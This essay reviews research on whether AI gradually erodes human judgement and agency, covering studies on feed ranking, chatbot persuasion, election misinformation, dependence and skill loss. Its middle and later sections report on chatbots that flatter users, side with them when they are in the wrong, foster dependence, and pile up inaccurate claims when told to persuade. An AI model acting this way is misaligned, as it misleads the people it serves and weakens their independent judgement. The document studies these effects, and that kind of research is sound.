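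Jedlička starts with *interpretation*. People respond to what they believe is happening, as depositors do in a bank run. When a company lays off staff, whether the public thinks AI was the cause may matter more than whether it was.

Shared beliefs can lead to *mobilisation*. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have recently gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička thinks many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects a countermovement of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes depend on AI companies.

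Differences in how governments regulate AI make a uniform worldwide decline less likely. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government tightly controls how companies deploy it. People in a country that automated too fast could compare it with other countries and see what they had lost.

*Reactance* is the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. People who find an AI bossy or intrusive may rebel against it, although others may grow attached to it and defend it.

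However, people can push back against AI without correcting anything. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 people in the United States talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers portrayed it as politically biased. Because ChatGPT was arguing against the mistaken belief, suspicion that might look healthy made the correction less effective.

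Jedlička does not claim that these mechanisms will keep society safe. He thinks they could produce a *social singularity*, a sudden break in how society works caused by people expecting a *technological* singularity, such as an AI that rapidly makes itself more intelligent. This expectation could set off unrest, revolution or a crackdown even if no such AI ever arrived. The upheaval might halt AI development. If the authorities suppressed the upheaval, they might entrench the existing order for decades.

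His historical examples are not very comforting either. The Luddites had little lasting effect, and the printing press helped to spread the ideas of the Reformation, which contributed to long religious wars. Jedlička also warns against *survivorship bias*, which here means assuming that the next society will escape its technological trap because past ones did. His critique makes a smooth slide into disempowerment look less likely, but it leaves open a wider range of futures, including violent ones.

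### Why more misinformation may not mislead more people

A more specific argument for calm is about misinformation. After ChatGPT's release, many commentators predicted that AI-generated text and images would overwhelm the public with falsehoods. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) replied in *Misinformation reloaded?* that supply had never limited the effect of misinformation. False stories were already plentiful and free, but the average internet user read very few of them. Their readers were mostly a small, active group who distrusted institutions or held strong partisan views, and who could already find all the misinformation they wanted. Attention is also limited, so extra stories mostly go unread.

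Better fakes face a similar obstacle, because most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see them. AI can also improve reliable news, which has a far larger audience. Suppose that one in every 100 articles people read is false. If AI led people to read 1% more true articles, the number of false articles they read would have to rise by 99% to match that increase. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that the boost to misinformation would have to be 20 to 100 times as large as the boost to reliable content to outweigh it.

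Their argument works well against the fear of a flood of propaganda, but they mention honest mistakes by chatbots without examining them in detail. They wrote that they saw no clear way for such mistakes to spread and create a significant risk for society. They also set aside the possibility of chatbots forming relationships with people, which they considered speculative at the time.

### Whether the argument extends to chatbots

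In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay about elections, Simon and Altay (2025) compare a chatbot's mistakes to those of friends and relatives. They argue that people hear wrong claims all the time but rarely change their politics as a result, because they weigh each claim against what they already know and how far they trust the source. They also point out that even long-term romantic partners seldom argue each other into new political views, so it is unclear why an AI companion would do better.

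Altay and Simon have changed their minds about how persuasive AI is more than about how dangerous it is. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, Altay calls the effects reported in recent chatbot experiments "much bigger" than those of classic political campaigns. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade people but thinks it may be harder to turn this ability into real influence outside experiments. Mercier did not co-write either of these later pieces.

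The original argument from demand applies poorly to advice. People who ask a chatbot about a drug want the truth and are already paying attention, and they get any mistake along with the answer. The comparison with friends also fails, because friends do not all make the same mistake. Couples' politics are a poor guide to questions people have no settled opinion on, such as whether two medicines are safe together.

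### How correction could fail

Simon, Altay and Mercier themselves supply one reply to the sceptics. They credit journalists, fact-checkers and other experts with keeping misinformation rare in rich democracies, and caution that most of their evidence comes from such countries. Correction therefore depends on institutions that AI might weaken. Simon and Altay concede that chatbots could draw people away from better sources and damage news organisations' finances, but say nobody has yet shown that this is happening.

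Correction may also come too late. Jedlička gives the example of fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after whole economies depended on them. Suppose regulators need ten years to understand a harm and act on it. A technology that spreads steadily to everyone over 40 years will have reached a quarter of the population by then, while one that spreads in five years will have reached everyone five years earlier.

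Whatever causes a mistake can also make people less likely to catch it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which a more conversational chatbot made people less sceptical, even when its answers were badly wrong. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) reports on a review of 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants. People have become harder to fool with AI-generated images, as the sceptics would predict, but they now often find false AI-generated text more believable than the truth.

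The sceptics also have evidence here. In the trials, brief advance explanations of how AI produces content and can go wrong made misinformation seem less credible by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of the unwarned group to between the 43rd and 33rd. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that short warnings work in politics too. In experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), later corrections reversed the false beliefs that an AI had produced. But those corrections were made by people who knew which beliefs were false, whereas a general warning can make people more careful without identifying which answers to doubt.

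### What each side should expect to see

If the sceptics are right, we should expect outsiders to find widespread AI errors within weeks or months, and people to stop acting on them soon after hearing the correction. Hospitals, banks and ministries would adopt AI cautiously and be able to withdraw it when it fails. Chatbot users would keep consulting independent sources, and public anger would lead to enforceable rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a falsifiable prediction that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

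The case for gradual scenarios would be stronger if serious errors lasted for years, or if people kept acting on them after a correction. It would also be stronger if news organisations shrank fastest where chatbot use grew fastest, or if institutions that wanted to drop an AI system no longer had the staff to do the work without it.

Counting successful corrections cannot show how often societies catch harm, because the count leaves out harms that nobody noticed. The hospital software and the ChatGPT update are famous because somebody noticed the problem. A fairer test would have specialists check a random sample of chatbot answers on medicine, law and money, keep a private record of the errors, and measure how long other people take to notice each one.

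## Evidence on whether AI changes what people believe and do

Sceptics and people who fear gradual harm disagree first about how much an AI's output changes people in the short run, which researchers can measure. If the effect on each person is tiny, having a billion users matters less than it seems to. Researchers have studied this effect on social media, where software ranks the posts people see, and in conversations with chatbots. There is now fairly good evidence about people's opinions soon afterwards, but much less about what they go on to do.

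### Facebook and the violence against the Rohingya

The gravest harm linked to ranking software took place in Myanmar. In August 2017, after insurgents attacked police posts and a military base, government troops began a brutal crackdown in Rakhine state. About 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled, and a year later most were living in refugee camps in Bangladesh, Stephanie Nebehay reported. A UN fact-finding mission found that genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity had taken place, according to *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (Irving, 2018). The mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had already told reporters that social media played a "determining role" and that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018).

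Two processes were at work, and one was a deliberate campaign. A New York Times investigation, summarised in a commentary reposted by Transcend, found that the army had used Facebook for years to spread hate propaganda and false news. This is what the misuse model predicts, and the army could have done much of it on a site that showed the newest posts first.

The other process was ranking, in which software promotes whatever people react to. This can spread frightening or hateful posts even if nobody at the company wants it to. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred of the Rohingya, and that the volume of such material created a significant risk of real violence.

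The evidence for the army's campaign is much more direct. Asia Times counted 289 mentions of Facebook in the mission's 444-page report, but most give the source of a statement or photograph that soldiers, officials or other public figures had posted. They document what powerful people said but do not measure how many more people saw it because of Facebook's ranking. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar* (2018), the mission wanted Facebook and other platforms to allow an independent and thorough examination of how people had used them to incite violence. Facebook (2018) published an assessment it had commissioned from a nonprofit, and the company admitted it had been too slow to act, according to FIHRRST's *How ‘unchecked’ impacts led Facebook to contribute to Myanmar violence* (2024).

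Myanmar is strong evidence that a social network can contribute to an atrocity, but it does not show how much of the harm would have happened without the army's intent. Even complete records of how each post reached its readers would not show what those readers would have done without seeing it. The army's propaganda and the network's amplification may also have strengthened each other, since propagandists who see which posts spread will write more like them.

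### What happens when researchers change the feed

Experiments can isolate the effect of ranking, though on far milder outcomes. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on a set of large trials:

- Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some users a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.
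- Another team removed most reshared posts from people's feeds for three months. Users learned less news, and again their attitudes stayed much the same, as CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* recounts.
- Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, took subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and hid political adverts from them for six weeks. They found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.
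- *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) describes a trial in which some users left the platforms altogether for six weeks. They took less part in politics, mainly online. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced votes for Donald Trump, but that result missed the threshold for significance that the researchers had set in advance.

For a few years, these results were the best evidence that feeds have little effect on people's politics. Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, complicate that conclusion.

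Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the content of the feed more precisely in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which Science published in 2025. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American users, who installed a browser extension. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of content, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds or added more of them to other people's.

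The outcome was *affective polarisation*, which is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. People rated their feelings towards those supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group, and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues point out that feelings in American society took about three years to cool by that much. But the margins of error were wide (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group), and the final survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows whether the change lasted beyond the week. People who saw fewer flagged posts also felt about 5 points less angry, on a scale of 100, while scrolling, but that effect had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X.

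Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking instead of a modified one. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks. The results depended on which feed people had been using before. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions to the right. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans emphasize, such as crime and immigration, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. Their party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change.

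Switching the algorithm off changed none of these things among people who had already been using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. This could explain the 2020 results. Those trials took the algorithm away from people it had already influenced, so they would have missed any effect that lasted after it was removed.

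Another possible explanation is that the 24% of users who had chosen the chronological feed differ from other people in ways the researchers could not measure. The study also covers only one platform in one summer.

It is unclear whether anyone intended the shift to the right. Elon Musk had bought the company by then, and the researchers say that effects like these depend on an owner's preferences. But they also cite earlier work that found the algorithm already favoured right-wing posts when Twitter introduced it in 2016, years before Musk bought the company. Ranking posts for engagement alone could produce such a tilt. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often.

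### Why a trial on individuals can miss an effect on everyone

All these experiments compare people whose feed changed with people whose feed did not. That comparison can go wrong when people influence one another.

Suppose a new ranking system directly makes each user 2 points more hostile to the other party, and people also pick up half of any change in their friends' average hostility. If researchers change the feeds of a few scattered users, their friends stay the same, and the researchers measure an effect of 2 points. If the company changes everyone's feed, the friends change too. The total effect, x, is then 2 + 0.5x, so x is 4 points. If people picked up 90% of their friends' change, the total effect would be 20 points.

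A bigger trial does not fix this. If half of all users are in the treatment group, their hostility rises by 3 points and everyone else's rises by 1 because they have friends in the treatment group, so the gap between the groups is still 2 points. A trial can also overestimate the effect on the whole network if people recoil from hostile friends.

A small trial also doesn't change what gets posted. Politicians and newspapers write for the feed most people have, so they have no reason to change their style when a thousand volunteers install a browser extension.

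Short trials can also miss effects that build up over years. According to the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the changes to Facebook's feed in 2020 moved affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations, while polarisation across the United States had grown by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, an average of about 0.007 every three months. Even if feeds had caused all of that growth, and removing the cause reversed it at the same speed, the effect would have been too small for a three-month trial to detect. The institute concludes that the trials were not big enough to test whether social media contributed substantially to polarisation, though it adds that there are other reasons to doubt that it did.

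A better design would change the feed for whole towns or groups of friends at once and compare them with other towns or groups. It would still miss slow effects unless it ran for years.

### How far a conversation can move an opinion

Chatbots have produced larger effects than feeds, at least when researchers tell them to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Science, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and rated the statement again.

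The average condition moved people 9.4 points compared with a control group, so someone who began at 40 would typically end near 49. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

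Post-training affected the models' persuasiveness more than personalization or scale, which many people had feared would matter most. Giving a model personal details about the participant added less than half a point, and training with ten times as much computing power added an estimated 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably of equal size, differed by 3.5 points because of how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage. (OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a release risk three months before these results appeared.) A small open model became as persuasive as the older GPT-4o version once the researchers used a second model to pick its most convincing replies. This raises concerns about misuse because the small model could run on a laptop.

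*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested AI persuasion in elections. People were randomly assigned to talk with an AI that backed one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A fourth experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. On a 100-point scale of preference, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points, and the effects in Canada and Poland were closer to 10. Television-style adverts usually achieve less. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The smaller American figure makes sense because most voters had firm views of both candidates. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect could differ outside an experiment.

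### More claims and more mistakes

In both studies, the AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the UK experiments, instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, better than storytelling or appeals to people's moral values. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Claims were less accurate in the most persuasive conditions. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional human checkers, rated 81% of the claims across all conversations as accurate. The average conversation contained about 6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or roughly one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions there were 22, of which 30%, or six to seven, were inaccurate. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. In the election experiments, Lin and colleagues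 found that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because a model that has to produce 20 supporting claims in nine minutes seems to run out of accurate ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. David Rand, an author of both papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are no more compelling than the truth.

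This result suggests that false information could spread without anyone intending it. A company could train a chatbot to be convincing, measure only whether it convinces people, and end up with a less truthful chatbot. However, the experiments do not show that accuracy has to fall. GPT-3.5 made fewer inaccurate claims than the much newer GPT-4.5, which suggests that accuracy depends a good deal on developers' choices.

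### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about AI and trained persuaders. The researchers set several leading models against human persuaders in typed conversations on British policy, with cash prizes of up to £1,000 for the best humans. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had an average of eight hours of paid research. Some later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

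| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human typing speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 14 |

No individual human was more persuasive than the AI was on average. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The AI's speed explains most of the gap. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when its speed wasn't limited. When the researchers held it to human speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters.

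The share of false claims participants heard had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up, and they felt as well informed by false claims as by true ones. These results weaken Simon and Altay's argument that people protect themselves by weighing new claims against what they know.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

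Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction hasn't strictly been refuted, because it was about getting people to act against their own interests, and nobody asked participants to do that. But it looks much less likely to be right than it did in 2025.

### The same influence can correct false beliefs

An AI that can change minds with many specific facts can also talk people out of mistakes. The best-known evidence is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in Science in 2024 by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

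This was a hard test, because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that facts could not change them. Later experiments found that an AI could also talk people into conspiracy theories. Together, the experiments suggest that the direction of the influence depends mostly on the AI's goal and accuracy, and that people resist only weakly either way. A society that relied on an accurate AI could therefore end up with fewer false beliefs than it has now. Any fair estimate of the harm from wrong answers has to subtract the benefit from right ones.

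### Getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured an outcome closer to real behaviour than opinions on a questionnaire, which take no effort to change. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to get people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they visited a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates.

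Talking with the AI for about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These points are shares of people, whereas the points in the opinion studies are distances along a scale. In the first experiment, the AI also got people to give about 8p more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

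Surprisingly, changes in opinion and changes in behaviour were unrelated. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the ones that most increased support for a petition were no better than the others at getting signatures (correlation 0.05). Of eight strategies, arguing from facts was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did, so the AI seems to have persuaded the first group and prompted the second to act.

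Results were similar for donations. In the last of the contests with human experts, 2,888 people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who talked to an AI gave 21p more than a control group. Those who talked to professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, gave 7p more than the control group. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

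These are real actions, but they take little effort, and the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on whether AI gets people to leave a job, refuse a vaccine or change how they vote in an actual election. We also don't know how many people would spend ten minutes arguing with a political chatbot without being paid. Several of these researchers think AI's influence will be limited more by the difficulty of getting people's attention than by its skill at persuasion.

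### Wrong answers about how to vote

In every conversation experiment so far, the AI had instructions to persuade. The sociotechnical argument is mostly about chatbots that get things wrong without such instructions. The US midterm elections of November 2026 provided a better test of that argument, because answers about the election have a clear standard of accuracy and a voter who follows a wrong one can lose their vote.

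Researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, realistic voter questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. For example, when asked about voting in a Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

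In response, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared that interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

Other tests found quite different error rates. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) classed 29% of answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% as likely to mislead a voter. The start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers to election questions, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted as an error and which questions it asked. The most useful figure is the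 share of answers that could cause somebody to lose their vote, which was 5.9% in one test and 12% in another.

Evidence is mixed on whether different chatbots make the same mistakes. In the October test, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of the voting questions and ChatGPT to a tenth, so a voter who asked both would often have received conflicting answers. But chatbots can also draw on the same bad source. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* describes how a BBC journalist spent about 20 minutes writing a fake blog post that declared him a champion hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating parts of it, though Claude did not. The same article reports that four chatbots in a Dutch test steered voters to two prominent parties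 in 56% of conversations, although the country has many more parties.

In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard found that chatbots mostly rejected false stories that foreign states had spread, and did better than ordinary search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both.

### From a wrong answer to a lost vote

In an AP-NORC poll from late September, 21% of American adults said they had used or would use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, while 12% would use it to find out how to vote and 10% for voter registration (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Before the local elections in May, nearly 5% of voters in Britain had used a chatbot to help decide whom to vote for (Erikson, 2026, *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*).

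If 12% of American adults each got one answer about how to vote, and 5.9% of those answers could mislead, then roughly 0.7% of adults, or nearly two million people, saw such an answer. Most of them would have come to no harm, because they were already registered, checked the official website or heard the right date from somebody else. If one in ten lost their vote, the total would be about 190,000, which could decide a close race but would hardly change national turnout. The one-in-ten figure matters most to this estimate, but it is purely an assumption, because the tests measured what chatbots said and nobody has measured how many voters acted on it.

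A chatbot company could test whether its answers keep people from voting. Before an election, it could randomly choose half of the users who ask how to vote and give them answers checked against official sources, while the other half got the ordinary service. With users' consent, researchers could then look up who voted, since American states record whether each person voted (though not for whom). If ordinary answers keep one in 170 askers from voting, as the guess above implies, the trial would need roughly 115,000 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the effect. That is too many for a university laboratory to recruit, but a small share of the users of a service with a billion. Randomizing by county instead of by individual would also capture the effect on voters who got the wrong date from a neighbour who had asked a chatbot.

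The same design would work for medicine or finance, with prescriptions or loan defaults measured instead of turnout. Researchers would need to record beliefs and actions for the same people, because the petition experiments suggest that one predicts the other poorly. Sceptics are confident that people rarely act on bad answers. That view would look justified, at least on the subject studied, if beliefs shifted but actions did not. It would be much harder to defend if people acted on wrong answers about as often as on right ones.

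## Evidence on whether the influence lasts and builds up

An effect seen on the day of a trial could later fade, stay level or grow. Suppose that a month of using an AI lowers people's scores by 1 point on a test marked out of 1,000. If half of the accumulated loss wears off every month, the total never exceeds 2 points. If none of it wears off, the total reaches 36 points after three years. If none wears off and each month's loss is 10% bigger than the last, the total reaches about 300 points over the same period. A one-month trial would show a 1-point loss in all three cases.

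AI's political persuasion seems to fade. In the contests with expert debaters, most of the AI's effect had disappeared when researchers asked participants again months later. But those participants had only one conversation, while many people use a chatbot every day. Daily use might make people more dependent on AI or make them think more alike, and it might strengthen errors that pass back and forth between people and AI.

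### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

The largest study of dependence in everyday use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project in a local forest. An AI might wrongly tell them that the forest is only scrubland, or press them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they don't really agree. Or they might be too busy to write to the council, and send an AI-written letter that misstates their view.

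Losing a skill does not always count under this definition. A sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars can still see the world accurately and act on their values. The definition is also much narrower than that of gradual disempowerment, which is lasting and affects whole institutions.

Chats rarely reveal what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, from none to severe. A severe case of distorted reality might be an AI confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. Another AI rated the chats, and its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

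In 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, the researchers found severe potential for distorted reality in about one in 1,300 (0.076%). Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer, though above one in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. Personal subjects were the riskiest. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

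Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. For example, some sent a partner an AI-drafted message and regretted it at once. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common overall, with a sharp rise around June 2025, and also became more common within the riskiest subjects. Signs of actual harm increased in the summer and then fell back.

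The cause is unclear. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it took months, so the releases cannot be the whole explanation. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. If a better model makes fewer plain mistakes, fewer people will complain about mistakes, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the remaining ratings. The study also looked at each conversation separately and did not follow anyone over time, so the share of worrying conversations could rise without any one person becoming more dependent.

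Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values, probably because many of them said they regretted it, but above average where users had adopted a distorted belief. A company that relies on ratings will therefore miss the people who do not know they have been misled, as OpenAI did with its flattering update. Training on such ratings could make the problem worse. However, a scoring model that Anthropic built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not clearly encourage or discourage disempowering ones.

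### What agreeable chatbots do in a day and in a month

Controlled trials can show cause and effect, which chat records cannot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models sided with the person asking in 51% of cases where a Reddit forum had judged that person to be in the wrong.

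The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more balanced AI. After eight exchanges, those with the flattering AI felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. They also trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again. This is what one would expect if dependence leads to more dependence, but the evidence comes from a single conversation per person and from what people said they would do.

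In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Participants either had no assigned AI or had 12 conversations about personal problems with an AI that was agreeable, neutral or challenging. Compared with the neutral group, the agreeable group became more inclined to take problems to the AI instead of to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. This change appeared early and then held steady. The agreeable group was also slightly less satisfied with its dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though it spent no less time with them.

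One measure, how well people felt the AI understood them, did rise over the weeks, and it rose fastest in the agreeable group. It rose even though the AI retained nothing between conversations, which is a further reason to doubt that the memory resets in Oberman's model would prevent dependence.

The best evidence on whether the influence builds up comes from a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered a model's internal activity to create versions ranging from cold to very warm, and had each person talk to one version every weekday. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

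Attachment did not fade in the same way. People reported feeling sadder each week when their conversations ended, and their sadness rose faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. By the end, people who had talked to warm versions scored about 6 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future than those who had talked to cold ones. In a separate group who had only one conversation, which version they used made no detectable difference a month later, so repetition seems to matter. Reliance on the AI also grew among people who discussed personal matters, who began 7 points above those who discussed politics and ended 10 points above.

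About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm AI instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. A month of conversations with a warm AI did not detectably improve participants' emotional or social health.

The two longer trials differ on one point, whether people feel more understood by the AI over time. They did in the American trial, but they felt less understood in the British one, which used a different model and different questions. Neither trial shows whether attachment would keep growing for a year. Surveys cover longer periods but have other problems. Among 331 people surveyed twice in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), the number who described their chatbot as some sort of companion rose from 173 to 217. But the comparison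 included only people who were still using chatbots at the second survey, so it left out anyone who had lost interest and stopped.

### Whether people lose skills

Dependence would be harder to reverse if people also forgot how to manage without the AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI helper for a set of fraction problems, then took it away without warning. On the last three problems, people who had lost the helper got 57% right, compared with 74% for people who had never had one.

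Part of that gap was an artefact of how the researchers screened participants. They excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with an AI could pass by copying its answers. A second experiment tested everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group. AI users also skipped more problems, but this time the difference could have been due to chance. The loss was largest among those who had asked the AI for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the two kinds of users may have differed in other ways.

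The session took about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiment shows a harm but does not show that the harm lasts. The same doubt applies to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), which followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real. AI help raised accuracy by 21%. On new items immediately after the help ended, accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. But unaided accuracy before each session's help did not change significantly. People seem to have stopped trying for a while after being helped and regained their usual ability by the next session.

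The effect depends on how the AI helps. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a trial in which high-school pupils who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse on their own than pupils who had practised without AI. A version of the chatbot that guided pupils towards the answer avoided most of this harm.

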